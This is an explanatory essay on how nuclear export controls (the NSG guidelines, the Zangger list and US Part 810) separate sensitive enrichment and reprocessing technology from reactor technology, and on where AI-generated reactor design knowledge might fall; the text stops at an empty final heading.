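# Sensitive and non-sensitive nuclear technology, and where AI-generated design knowledge falls

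## Why enrichment and reprocessing are treated differently from reactors

Sensitive nuclear technology is the part of civil nuclear engineering that can directly yield weapons-usable material. It covers enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, one of uranium's isotopes (variants of an element that differ in atomic mass). Reprocessing chemically separates plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel. US law also includes the production of heavy water, which certain reactors need. The term excludes most reactor engineering. Governments control reactor exports too, but the United States, China and Russia compete to sell reactors abroad, while the main supplier states have agreed to be especially cautious about exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology.

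AI systems now help engineers design reactors and study fuel cycles, so someone has to decide whether the systems' output counts as sensitive technology. That is hard to do without knowing why enrichment and reprocessing are treated differently from reactors.

The distinction is older than the civil nuclear industry. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a 1946 plan for the international control of atomic energy by a group advising the US government, divided nuclear work into "safe" and "dangerous" activities. Dangerous activities were those that solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in sufficient quantity and quality, and turning that into a weapon. The report classed enrichment, plutonium separation, mining and reactors for making plutonium as dangerous. It classed certain power reactors as safe, provided somebody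 supervised their design and operation.

The group expected the line to move ("it will not stay fixed"), and it has. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, does not apply its standard safeguards to uranium in mines and ore mills. The full procedures begin once the uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel.

### From ore to used fuel

Miners extract uranium ore, and mills concentrate it. Conversion plants purify the concentrate and put it into a chemical form suitable for enrichment. Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own, and 0.7 percent uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to between 3 and 5 percent, the usual level for power reactors. Fabrication plants then make the enriched uranium into fuel rods and bundle the rods into assemblies for the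 reactor.

In the reactor, uranium atoms split and give off heat, which drives turbines. Some of the uranium-238 also absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, so an ordinary power reactor unavoidably makes plutonium as it generates electricity. Every 18 to 24 months the operator has to replace fuel that no longer produces power economically. About 95 percent of that used fuel is still uranium and about 1 percent is plutonium, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Considerations for Reprocessing of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2025). The other 4 percent is fission products, the intensely radioactive fragments of split atoms.

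Used fuel first cools in pools of water, and operators later move much of it to dry steel containers. In a once-through cycle, the owner stores the fuel and eventually buries it. This is US policy, although the country still has no repository. In a closed cycle, a reprocessing plant recovers the uranium and plutonium for new fuel. France, Russia and a few other countries do this.

Weapons-usable material can leave this chain in separated form at two points. An enrichment plant can produce highly enriched uranium, defined as uranium with 20 percent or more uranium-235, and a reprocessing plant can separate plutonium. Everywhere else, the material has too low a concentration of uranium-235 or is too thoroughly mixed with other materials to be usable in a weapon.

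The uranium route does not involve a reactor, since enrichment happens before the fuel reaches one. The plutonium route needs a reactor to make the plutonium and a second, quite different plant to extract it. Heavy water is relevant to the plutonium route because reactors that use it, such as Canada's CANDU design, can run on natural uranium, so their owners do not need enrichment.

### Why an enrichment plant is sensitive whatever it makes

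Each pass through an enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so the plant repeats the step many times. The same process can continue past the 5 percent or so used in most reactor fuel. Because the technology is the same for reactor fuel and weapons material, a country that builds an enrichment plant to secure its own fuel supply also gains the capability to produce weapons material. The National Academies' *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* identifies this as the central concern about any large expansion of nuclear power, and applies it to reprocessing as well.

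The early part of enrichment is the hardest, which makes the problem worse. This difficulty is measured in separative work, the amount of sorting needed to turn uranium of one concentration into a given quantity of another. It depends on the concentrations in the starting material, the product and the waste, but not on the type of machine.

Most of the sorting in enrichment is done by the time uranium reaches 5 percent uranium-235, when it is still ordinary reactor fuel. As a rough calculation, take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which seven are uranium-235. If no uranium-235 is wasted, reaching 5 percent means removing about 860 of the other atoms, which leaves only about 130 unwanted atoms.

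Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, calculates that 71 percent of the separative work needed to make weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium is complete once it is enriched to 5 percent uranium-235. Carlson (2024), in *HALEU*, puts the work remaining at that point at about 16 percent of the total. The estimates differ mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how much uranium-235 is left in the waste. By either estimate, if a state has an enrichment plant and a stock of ordinary reactor fuel, most of the separative work for weapons-grade uranium is already done.

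An enrichment plant can be too small to make commercial sense and still be a serious proliferation concern, because a power reactor needs a large amount of slightly enriched uranium every year, while a weapons programme needs a small amount of highly enriched uranium once. Iran's one large power reactor, at Bushehr, runs on fuel that Russia supplies and takes back. Holdren estimates that Iran's enrichment plants together could not have kept that reactor in fuel, even before Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. They were still large enough to matter for weapons, and Iran had used them to enrich uranium to 60 percent.

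*Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), a report by an expert group that the IAEA convened, describes five risks of such plants. The operator might divert material, thieves might steal it, or the host country might "break out" by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and running the plant without international control. These three risks concern a particular plant and the material inside it. Sensitive know-how might also spread to people who should not have it, and a state might build a second plant in secret. These last two risks extend beyond the declared plant, because its engineers will still know how to build another one however closely inspectors watch it.

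### Why plutonium in used fuel is hard to use

A country with a power reactor but no reprocessing plant has plutonium it cannot readily use. The plutonium is about 1 percent of the used fuel, and the fission products around it are so radioactive that the fuel is extremely dangerous to approach without heavy shielding. Specialists call such fuel "self-protecting". The Congressional Research Service considers plutonium in this state a relatively low proliferation risk unless someone separates it.

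Reprocessing removes the radiation barrier that helps protect spent fuel from theft. In *Nonproliferation Implications and Security Risks* (2023), the National Academies found that fuel cycles that separate weapons-usable material carry greater proliferation and terrorism risks than once-through cycles, because the separated material is no longer evenly mixed with highly radioactive waste. Even without reprocessing, old fuel slowly becomes easier to handle, because after the first years most of its penetrating radiation comes from an isotope that loses half its strength every 30 years. The National Academies also note that the traditional radiation threshold for calling fuel self-protecting may be too low to deter a determined thief.

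The IAEA publishes rough estimates of how long a state would need to turn various materials into metal weapon components. The estimate is one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds and one to three months for plutonium not yet separated from irradiated fuel. Both estimates assume that every necessary plant already exists and that the state has already tested its processes, so the gap between them leaves out the main obstacle for a state without a reprocessing plant, which is building one.

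Iran is again the clearest case. Its Bushehr reactor makes plutonium whenever it runs, but Holdren treats uranium as the only weapons material Iran can currently produce itself, because it has nowhere to reprocess the fuel.

Civil reprocessing also leaves stocks of separated plutonium. The world held about 560 tonnes at the end of 2022, according to International Panel on Fissile Materials figures cited by the Congressional Research Service. About 140 tonnes was available for weapons. The other 420 tonnes was not, in some cases only because its owners had produced it outside weapons programmes or had promised not to use it for weapons.

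### Safeguards and the significant quantity

Safeguards are the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection for verifying that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without recognised nuclear weapons to accept a standard safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in the country's peaceful programme, declared or not. Inspectors check the operator's records against their own measurements, put seals and cameras on stored material, and take environmental samples that can reveal undeclared work. They look for missing material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared sites. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and reached conclusions for 175 of them. The other 15 had an older form of agreement, meant for countries with very little nuclear material, that limits what inspectors can establish.

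To plan safeguards, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it can no longer exclude the possibility of a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For uranium, it is the amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 if the uranium is highly enriched, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 if it is enriched to less than 20 percent. These figures allow for losses in processing, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses, the amounts needed to sustain a chain reaction.

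The IAEA also aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. It raised this goal with Iran in July 2025, when its check on the country's stock was already overdue (IAEA, 2025).

Some advocates of nuclear exports think this system and the difficulty of enrichment resolve the proliferation concern about reactors. The Energy for Growth Hub's *Dispelling Overblown Security Risks of Nuclear Exports* (2026) points out that more than 30 countries have nuclear power plants and only nine have nuclear weapons. It concludes that the proliferation risk comes from enriching fuel, not from having power plants, and that inspectors would quickly catch a state that cheated.

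The first half of that is a fair summary of the physics for uranium. The count of countries is weaker evidence than it looks because it leaves out those that started weapons programmes and gave them up. The confidence in inspectors assumes that they can get in. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 and that inspectors had still not seen in November 2026. Governments know that Iran is keeping inspectors out, but they do not have a verified account of what is in the plant.

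Many governments have concluded that countries new to nuclear power should have reactors but buy their fuel from others. The Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* describes proposals of this kind, which range from asking countries to formally promise to give up enrichment and reprocessing to softer arrangements in which they simply do not run such plants.

### Material, equipment and knowledge

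A supplier can provide nuclear material, such as enriched uranium; equipment, from a single component to a whole plant; or knowledge, in the form of designs, data, software, training or advice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's main export clause, Article III.2, names only material and equipment. It forbids members to send states without nuclear weapons any nuclear material, or any equipment or material specially designed for processing, using or producing it, unless safeguards apply to the nuclear material involved.

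The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), 48 governments that agree on common conditions for nuclear exports, went further by adding technology, including software, to its lists. Its account of its rules, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), calls enrichment and reprocessing facilities, equipment and technology "particularly sensitive".

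Knowledge is harder to control than materials or equipment. An inspector can weigh uranium, and a customs officer can stop a crate, but a design file can cross borders without passing a checkpoint. The sender keeps a copy, and the file cannot be taken back once sent. Some nuclear knowledge is explicit, meaning people can record and send it as text, drawings, data or code. The rest is tacit skill, which people gain through practice or from skilled colleagues and never fully write down.

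AI systems produce text, data and code, so the nuclear knowledge they add is explicit, at least initially. Much of what engineers want from them concerns reactors, which are on the less restricted side of the line. Whether making reactor design knowledge easier to obtain brings any state or group closer to separated material or a weapon depends partly on the route. A reactor design contributes nothing directly to the uranium route, but it covers the first of the two plants needed for the plutonium route. The answer also depends on how far the skills for building reactors carry over to enrichment and reprocessing, and on whether a shortage of written designs ever held anyone back.

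## How the control lists draw the line

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device beneath the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from a research reactor near Mumbai that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. India separated the plutonium in a reprocessing plant it had built itself. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had not given up the right to carry one out.

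Exporting governments had already begun to coordinate their rules. The treaty's export clause, Article III.2, applies to equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear work, but the treaty does not define that phrase. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) records that 15 states began meeting in Vienna in 1971, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on what it meant. The IAEA published the Zangger Committee's list in September 1974, less than four months after the Indian test. People called it the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards.

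The Zangger Committee has 39 members, but it only interprets Article III.2, which doesn't cover knowledge, so its list doesn't either. Argentina, which chaired the NSG at the time of the treaty's 2022 review conference, gave "design information to build a reactor" as an example of what the article leaves out, in a statement reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. A government that applied only the treaty would have to block an unsafeguarded export of a reactor vessel, but it could allow the export of the vessel's drawings.

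The NSG began in response to the Indian test. In 1975 Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany started meeting in London. The group was open to suppliers outside the treaty, which mattered because France did not join until 1992. In 1978 the group published guidelines with its own trigger list, based on the Zangger Committee's. It was then inactive until 1991.

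Iraq's secret weapons programme led the suppliers to start meeting again. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation traces the group's second set of guidelines, published in 1992, to the discovery that Iraq had misused dual-use imports, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The NSG's own history, which the IAEA circulated, describes how an unnamed member of the treaty bought dual-use items that the guidelines did not cover and used them to build items on the trigger list.

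The guidelines therefore have two parts, with Part 1 covering the trigger list and Part 2 the dual-use list. Neither part is legally binding. The NSG has no secretariat and does not decide on individual exports. Each government writes the guidelines into its own law and decides its own exporters' applications.

In April 2026 the IAEA published the current editions of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines as INFCIRC/254, Part 1 (revision 15) and Part 2 (revision 13). They include the changes that the group's members agreed from 2023 to 2025. An outline by the group (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026) shows that Part 1 keeps the paragraph numbers of the July 2023 edition, *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2023). The only list change it reports from the 2025 annual meeting concerned a gas-cooling machine on the dual-use list.

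### Reactors are on the trigger list

The trigger list starts with nuclear material, which includes natural uranium, thorium, enriched uranium and plutonium. It then has seven categories of plant, equipment and other material:

- nuclear reactors and their equipment
- heavy water and high-purity graphite for use in reactors
- reprocessing plants
- plants that make reactor fuel
- enrichment plants
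- plants that produce heavy water
- plants that convert uranium and plutonium into the forms needed for fuel or enrichment

Reactors count as non-sensitive, but they are still controlled and come first on the control lists. A company that wants to export a power reactor needs a licence from its government, and the buyer's government has to accept a set of conditions.

The reactor entry covers every kind of fission reactor, including advanced designs, regardless of coolant, fuel arrangement or purpose. Fusion reactors are not on the list. The entry includes both complete reactors and their main components, such as the vessel, control rods, coolant pumps and the tubes that hold the fuel.

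The Nuclear Suppliers Group defines the limits of a reactor by function. A reactor includes whatever is inside the vessel or attached directly to it, the equipment that controls the power level, and the components that contain, touch or control the coolant flowing through the core. The control list therefore covers a heat exchanger in the main cooling circuit but not one in the emergency cooling system. It also excludes the turbine hall, which is much like a coal plant's.

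For equipment, the test is still the treaty's phrase, "especially designed or prepared". An ordinary industrial pump does not meet it, even if a nuclear plant buys one. Because the trigger list is illustrative, governments can apply the same rules to unlisted items within a reactor's functional limits. They have also agreed to try to stop exporters from getting around the controls by shipping a plant in parts.

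The Zangger Committee tends to update its list after the technology has developed. In 1984 it added detail on centrifuge enrichment to reflect developments of the previous ten years. In 1994 it made its largest expansion of the enrichment section, adding equipment lists for several methods that the earlier text had covered thinly or not at all. It added a section on uranium conversion only in 2000.

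### The conditions that apply to every item

Before a supplier exports anything on the trigger list to a state without recognised nuclear weapons, it should obtain a formal promise from that state's government. Under paragraph 2, the promise must exclude any use that would result in "any nuclear explosive device". This wording covers both weapons and peaceful explosions, which India treated as distinct.

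Paragraph 4 sets the most demanding general condition, which is that the receiving state must have full-scope safeguards, meaning an IAEA agreement that covers its whole peaceful nuclear programme, now and in the future. The NSG adopted the rule in 1992. Without it, a state could accept inspectors at an imported reactor and leave another plant uninspected. The rule exempts contracts that predate it and exports that an existing safeguarded plant needs to operate safely.

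The supplier also has to plan for the safeguards agreement to fail. If it ends, the recipient must accept a new one covering whatever the supplier provided. If the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards, the two governments should arrange some other form of verification. A recipient that refuses should let the supplier take back the items, along with any listed items derived from them. The supplier could feasibly recover fuel or a pump this way, but not the knowledge the recipient's engineers gained with them.

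Under paragraph 3, the receiving government is responsible for the physical protection of the material and facilities against theft and unauthorised use, at levels agreed with the supplier and consistent with IAEA recommendations.

Paragraph 9 covers retransfer, in which a recipient passes an item on to someone else. The new recipient must give the same assurances as the original one. For enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water production, the original recipient also needs the supplier's consent, including for plants "of the same type" that it has derived from the supplied one. A general note defines plants as being of the same type if their design, construction or operation relies on the same or similar physical or chemical processes. A state that copies an imported enrichment plant therefore needs the original supplier's consent to sell the copy.

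Finally, a supplier that meets all these conditions may still have to refuse an export. Under paragraph 10, which the NSG added in 1994, governments should authorise an export only when they are satisfied that it would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons or be diverted to nuclear terrorism. This covers cases in which a state has signed all the required agreements but its intentions still look doubtful.

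The NSG made the largest exception to these rules for India. In 2008 it agreed that its members could export trigger list items to India's safeguarded civil facilities, even though India remained outside the treaty and kept an uninspected military programme. India had promised to separate its civil and military plants, tighten its export controls and continue its moratorium on nuclear testing.

### What suppliers add for enrichment and reprocessing

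Paragraph 6 starts by asking suppliers to exercise "restraint" in exporting sensitive facilities, equipment, technology and weapons-usable material. The word alone left each supplier to decide how much restraint to show. The criteria that now follow it come from an amendment described in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines for the export of sensitive technologies* (2011). Suppliers should not authorise exports of enrichment or reprocessing plants, equipment or technology unless the recipient meets at least these criteria:

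- It belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and fully complies with it.
- The IAEA has not reported it for a serious breach of its safeguards agreement that is still under consideration, and the agency's board is not asking it to take further steps to restore confidence.
- It follows the NSG guidelines and has reported to the United Nations Security Council that it has effective export controls.
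- It has signed an agreement with the supplier that covers non-explosive use, permanent safeguards and retransfer.
- It has promised the supplier to meet agreed standards of physical protection.
- It has committed itself to IAEA safety standards and follows the international safety conventions.

The recipient should also have an Additional Protocol in force, which gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access than the standard agreement. Until then, it can rely on a regional nuclear accounting system approved by the IAEA's board, such as the one Argentina and Brazil run.

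India's case illustrates the difference between the two tiers. The 2008 exception lets suppliers sell India reactors, but selling it an enrichment plant would still depart from the guidelines, because the exception left all the other provisions in place and India fails the first criterion.

The criteria are mostly matters of record, such as whether a treaty is in force. A state must meet all six, but suppliers can still refuse the export because they may also consider "any relevant factors" at their own discretion. Suppliers should consult the other NSG governments before such an export begins and encourage the recipient to accept a plant with foreign or multinational participation instead of a purely national one.

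Paragraph 7 adds arrangements that apply only to enrichment. First, the supplier should seek a legally binding promise that nobody will modify or operate the plant, or any other plant that uses the same equipment or technology, to enrich uranium above 20 percent. The supplier should also try to design the plant so that it cannot exceed that limit. The limit is a weaker barrier than it seems because most of the separative work needed to reach weapons grade comes before 5 percent. A state could keep to the limit for years and still accumulate material that has already received most of that work.

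The other main arrangement concerns knowledge. For enrichment methods demonstrated on a significant scale by the end of 2008, suppliers should avoid transferring "enabling design and manufacturing technology" as far as practicable, and should seek the recipient's agreement to take the equipment or plant under conditions that do not "permit or enable replication". The industry calls this a black-box sale. The buyer receives a working plant and learns how to run it, but not how to make the machines inside. The enrichment plant at Eunice, New Mexico, uses European centrifuges on these terms.

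Suppliers make black-box sales because inspectors cannot rule out that the engineers at a declared plant might go on to build a secret one. The supplier may still share information, but only as much as the buyer's regulators need and the buyer needs to install and operate the plant safely. Under the guidelines, suppliers can thus share operating knowledge within limits but should withhold knowledge of how to design and manufacture the machines, even from a trusted customer.

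Companies or governments may jointly develop newer enrichment methods under fewer restrictions at first, but the black-box rules must apply before they deploy a prototype. Partners in a joint enrichment enterprise may share enabling technology with one another if they agree to. Paragraph 7 provides for NSG members to review all these arrangements every five years, beginning in 2013, to account for changes in enrichment technology and commercial practice.

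### When knowledge counts as technology

On the control lists, "technology" means knowledge rather than machines. The Nuclear Suppliers Group defines it as "specific information required for the 'development', 'production', or 'use'" of a listed item. Under the group's guidelines, governments should examine transfers of technology directly associated with an item as strictly as they examine the item itself, as far as their laws permit.

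The definition's three stages cover an item's whole life. Development is everything before production, including design research, design concepts, design analysis, layouts and the testing of prototypes. Production includes construction, manufacture, assembly, inspection and quality assurance. Use includes operation, installation, maintenance and repair. A preliminary reactor concept can therefore count as technology long before anyone is ready to build it.

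The information can be technical data, which includes blueprints, diagrams, models, formulae, specifications and manuals, or technical assistance, which includes instruction, skills, training, working knowledge and consulting. Because they include technical assistance, the lists cover at least some tacit knowledge. An engineer who spends a month teaching a foreign team to assemble a listed component is transferring technology, even without bringing any documents.

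The control lists define software as one or more computer programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". The controls apply to software especially designed or prepared for the development, production or use of a listed item. A program written for designing reactor cores could qualify, but a general-purpose spreadsheet would not, even if a reactor designer used it.

The definition of technology applies regardless of who or what produced the information, including an AI system. It relies on the words "specific" and "required", which the guidelines do not define. A full set of manufacturing drawings for a pump is plainly specific information required to build it, while a textbook account of why reactors need coolant plainly is not. A licensing officer must judge most cases in between, such as a detailed comparison of several pump layouts.

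Two exemptions limit these controls. The first covers technology or software "in the public domain", meaning it has been made available without restrictions on its further dissemination. Copyright does not count as a restriction, so a journal article behind a paywall can be in the public domain for this purpose, but a design that a company shows to selected customers under a confidentiality agreement is not.

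The exemption for basic scientific research covers experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not primarily directed towards a practical aim. Measuring how a nucleus absorbs neutrons would normally qualify, but using the measurements to improve a particular reactor would not. The results of the reactor work would become exempt under the public-domain rule once the researchers had published them without restrictions.

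Both exemptions apply to enrichment and reprocessing as well as to reactors, so the distinction between sensitive and non-sensitive technology differs from the one between secret and public knowledge. Some information about enrichment is in university textbooks and exempt from control, while much information about ordinary power reactors is proprietary and controlled.

### Separating isotopes of other elements

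Hospitals, laboratories and industry use separated isotopes of many elements besides uranium. The plants that produce these isotopes are not enrichment plants under the trigger list, but some use closely related processes. A company could therefore learn much of what it needs for uranium enrichment from a project that doesn't involve uranium.

In a general note in Part 1, the Nuclear Suppliers Group recognises that, for certain processes, uranium enrichment is closely related to the separation of "other elements", defined as all elements except hydrogen, uranium and plutonium. Under the note, governments should review whether their licensing, classification and security rules adequately protect such work. In particular cases, they should protect it in essentially the same way as uranium enrichment. They should also be cautious about equipment and technology that began in uranium enrichment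 and moved to other uses, for example in the chemical industry.

The note is advice to governments and does not add a category to the list, but it recognises that a product's name is a poor guide to how sensitive the knowledge behind it is. AI-generated designs raise the same difficulty, because requests about medical isotopes and requests about uranium can call for overlapping answers.

### What the dual-use list adds

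Part 2 covers equipment, materials, software and technology that have ordinary industrial uses but could make a major contribution to a nuclear explosive or to a fuel cycle without safeguards. Unlike the trigger list, it also covers weaponisation, the work of turning nuclear material into a weapon. Its entries are narrower and more exact than the trigger list's. The history circulated by the IAEA describes Part 2 as a "definitive" list limited to items that are both significant and controllable, whereas the trigger list gives illustrative examples.

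The controls are correspondingly lighter. Selling a listed machine tool to a factory that makes car parts does not involve the country's whole nuclear programme, so exporters concentrate on who the buyer is and what the buyer intends to do. When a government refuses an export, it notifies the other members, which have agreed not to approve the same transfer without consulting it first. This is meant to stop a buyer from trying suppliers until one agrees.

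If more than one NSG government has refused dual-use exports under Part 2 to organisations in a country, suppliers should be especially restrained about sending that country sensitive items from Part 1.

No list can name everything, so in 2004 the NSG added a "catch-all" provision. It gives governments a basis for controlling unlisted nuclear-related exports that are, or may be, intended for a nuclear weapons programme. A file or component that normally needs no export licence can therefore require one when the exporter has reason to suspect that the recipient wants it for such a programme.

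### How the United States applies the line

The guidelines take effect only through national law. In the United States, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, three agencies share the work. The commission licenses exports of nuclear equipment and material, the Department of Commerce handles dual-use items, and the Department of Energy controls unclassified nuclear technology and assistance under a regulation known as Part 810. The export of a reactor vessel therefore comes under the commission, while the export of its drawings comes under the Department of Energy.

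Part 810 of the Code of Federal Regulations applies to anyone under US jurisdiction who directly or indirectly takes part in developing or producing special nuclear material abroad, and to transfers of technology for a list of nuclear activities. Special nuclear material is plutonium, uranium-233 or enriched uranium. Because an ordinary power reactor makes plutonium as it runs, the regulation covers helping a foreign country with a power reactor. Sharing controlled technology inside the United States can also count as a transfer, if a company shares it with a foreign employee who is neither a permanent resident nor protected by asylum or refugee status.

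The Department of Energy's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016) uses almost the same definitions of development, production and use as the NSG. Its examples of assistance include consulting, training and "the use of computer codes". It also rejects any minimum threshold, so even a small piece of controlled technology remains controlled within a large, otherwise unrestricted project.

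The regulation sorts transfers into two tiers. One is general authorization, which lets an exporter proceed without applying, though the exporter still has to report what it does. This tier covers most transfers of ordinary reactor technology to countries on an approved list. The government chooses these countries based on whether they have a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, their non-proliferation record and the importance of the trade. It added Thailand in May 2026, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis.

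The Secretary of Energy grants specific authorizations case by case. The State Department has to agree, and the Secretary also consults the Defense and Commerce departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An exporter needs this authorization to send even ordinary reactor technology to a country that is not on the approved list, but can send the same technology to a listed country without applying.

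An exporter always needs a specific authorization to transfer "sensitive nuclear technology", even to a close ally. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) defines this as information "which is not available" to the public and which is important to designing, building, operating or maintaining a plant for enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water production. The definition excludes Restricted Data, the category of nuclear information that US law keeps secret, because stricter rules cover it.

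The Code of Federal Regulations' *Activities requiring specific authorization* (2015) adds a list of activities that always need case-by-case approval. Enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water production are on it, and so are several that are outside the legal definition of sensitive nuclear technology:

- separating isotopes of other elements, if the process could be applied directly or indirectly to uranium or plutonium
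- making reactor fuel that contains plutonium
- developing, producing or using a production reactor, meaning one designed or used mainly to make plutonium or uranium-233
- developing, producing or using a particle accelerator system built for the same purpose

The US boundary therefore falls within reactor engineering. Power reactors and production reactors have much in common, but the law treats production reactor technology as strictly as enrichment technology. Both kinds of reactor make plutonium, so the distinction depends on the reactor's purpose as well as its physics.

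The rules draw a similar line within medical isotope production. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally authorized activities* allows exporters to share technology for extracting molybdenum-99, an isotope used in diagnostic scans, from irradiated uranium targets. The authorization does not cover work that also purifies and recovers the enriched uranium, or that involves significant components useful for reprocessing reactor fuel. Separate general authorizations cover emergency help and safety assistance to foreign reactors under safeguards, with notice to the Department of Energy.

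Part 810 leaves out uranium mining and milling, although *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had classed mining as dangerous. It also leaves out fusion reactors but covers their supporting systems that separate hydrogen isotopes, because that technology is relevant to producing heavy water.

The US exemptions differ slightly from the NSG's. The United States exempts published information and technology prepared for publication. It also exempts "fundamental research", which includes applied research and engineering whose results researchers would ordinarily publish. This exemption depends mainly on whether the results are meant to be open, rather than on the purpose of the research, as in the NSG's rules. A university team working on a practical reactor improvement could therefore be exempt in the United States before it publishes anything, even though its work is not basic scientific research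 in the NSG's sense.

In the Department of Energy's examples, university research for a company qualifies for this exemption if the university is free to publish the results, but not if the company can first remove whatever it wants to keep as a trade secret. The 2012 edition of the regulation also stated that an explanation or interpretation of public information was exempt only if it was also public. The department's 2016 guidance, which followed a full revision of the rules, defines public information without that condition.

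The table compares how Part 1 of the NSG guidelines and Part 810 treat technology in different areas.

| Area | NSG guidelines, Part 1 | US Part 810 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Paragraph 6 criteria, plus the limits in paragraph 7 | Specific authorization for every country |
| Reprocessing | Paragraph 6 criteria | Specific authorization for every country |
| Heavy water production | General conditions, plus supplier's consent for retransfer | Specific authorization for every country |
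| Separation of other elements' isotopes | Caution, with protection equal to enrichment in some cases | Specific authorization if the process could apply to uranium or plutonium |
| Making plutonium fuel | General conditions for fuel fabrication, with restraint over the plutonium itself | Specific authorization for every country |
| Production reactors | General conditions for reactors | Specific authorization for every country |
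| Ordinary power reactors | General conditions for reactors | General authorization for approved countries, specific for others |

Both systems treat enrichment and reprocessing as sensitive and place ordinary reactors in a lower tier that is still controlled. The United States requires more scrutiny for the areas in between, so whether a reactor design is "sensitive" can depend on which rules a person has in mind.

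### The dispute over fairness

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination". It also commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. It does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. Iran and many developing countries have long argued that the article gives members a right to the whole fuel cycle, and that suppliers have no authority to withhold some peaceful technology while sharing the rest.

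The NSG acknowledges in the history that the IAEA circulated that critics are concerned the group has sought to deprive states of the benefits of nuclear technology and has imposed requirements on governments that had no say in writing them. Its meetings are confidential, which adds to the suspicion.

Both camps can cite the treaty's review conferences. In 1995 the members endorsed full-scope safeguards as a condition for new nuclear supplies, a rule the NSG had adopted three years earlier. In 2000 they asked that supplier arrangements be transparent and not hamper peaceful nuclear development. The 2010 action plan encouraged governments to use multilaterally negotiated guidelines in writing their export controls and called for respect for each country's fuel-cycle policies. The 2022 conference ended without agreement, but its committee chair's text, reprinted by the James Martin Center for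 Nonproliferation Studies, referred to the right of all members, "in particular developing States", to full access to nuclear material, equipment and technological information.

The suppliers reply that they aim to make peaceful trade possible, since few governments would export nuclear technology without assurances about its use. They say that NSG members have refused listed items to few members of the treaty, and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. They also apply Part 1 to one another, and most of them are importers without a complete fuel cycle. Paragraph 7 requires suppliers to apply the enrichment rules in line with Article IV, without abrogating the rights of states that meet the paragraph 6 criteria.

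The low number of refusals is weak evidence on enrichment and reprocessing. The count covers everything on the lists, most of which is not sensitive, and leaves out governments that never applied because they expected to be refused. It also does not include black-box sales, although the buyer does not receive the knowledge that Article IV's supporters most want to share.

The suppliers' better argument rests on the treaty's text. A right to develop a technology does not obviously include a right to buy it from a particular seller, and Article IV requires peaceful nuclear work to conform with the treaty's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons. A supplier with good reason to fear a weapons programme can therefore refuse an export without denying the buyer's right to develop the technology.

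This leaves the complaint about unequal treatment unresolved. A state can meet every criterion in paragraph 6 and still receive only a sealed plant, while partners in a joint enrichment enterprise may share the enabling technology among themselves. The 2008 exception for India made the inequality harder to defend, because it opened reactor trade to a country outside the treaty without the full-scope safeguards that the NSG required of every other state not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state.

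The disagreement matters in practice because states adopt the sensitive tier voluntarily. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges every state to have "appropriate" controls on nuclear-related materials, but governments differ over what is appropriate. A supplier outside the NSG that considers the tier unfair has no treaty obligation to adopt it, so the same design file could need a minister's approval in one country and no licence in another.

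## Reactor designs that cross the line

US law already treats some reactor engineering as sensitive, because Part 810 controls production reactors as strictly as enrichment. Other reactors overlap with sensitive technology because they run on natural uranium, breed plutonium, process their own fuel on site, or need fuel much closer to weapons material than ordinary reactor fuel is. Engineers have sound civil reasons for most of these choices, so a regulator cannot treat an unusual design as evidence of a weapons programme.

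### Reactors built to make plutonium

A production reactor is designed to make plutonium, whereas a power reactor is designed to generate cheap, reliable electricity and makes plutonium as a by-product. The physics is the same in both, but a production reactor gives its operator easier access to the fuel. In a light-water reactor, the standard type of power reactor, the operator has to shut the plant down and open the vessel to reach the fuel, which is expensive and easy for inspectors to notice.

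Some reactors have both generated power and made plutonium for weapons. Britain's Calder Hall, which opened as a power station in 1956, did both. The US rule depends on a reactor's main purpose, which a set of drawings may not reveal. The trigger list avoids that problem by treating all fission reactors alike and relying on safeguards to show how the owner uses the plant.

### Research reactors and natural uranium

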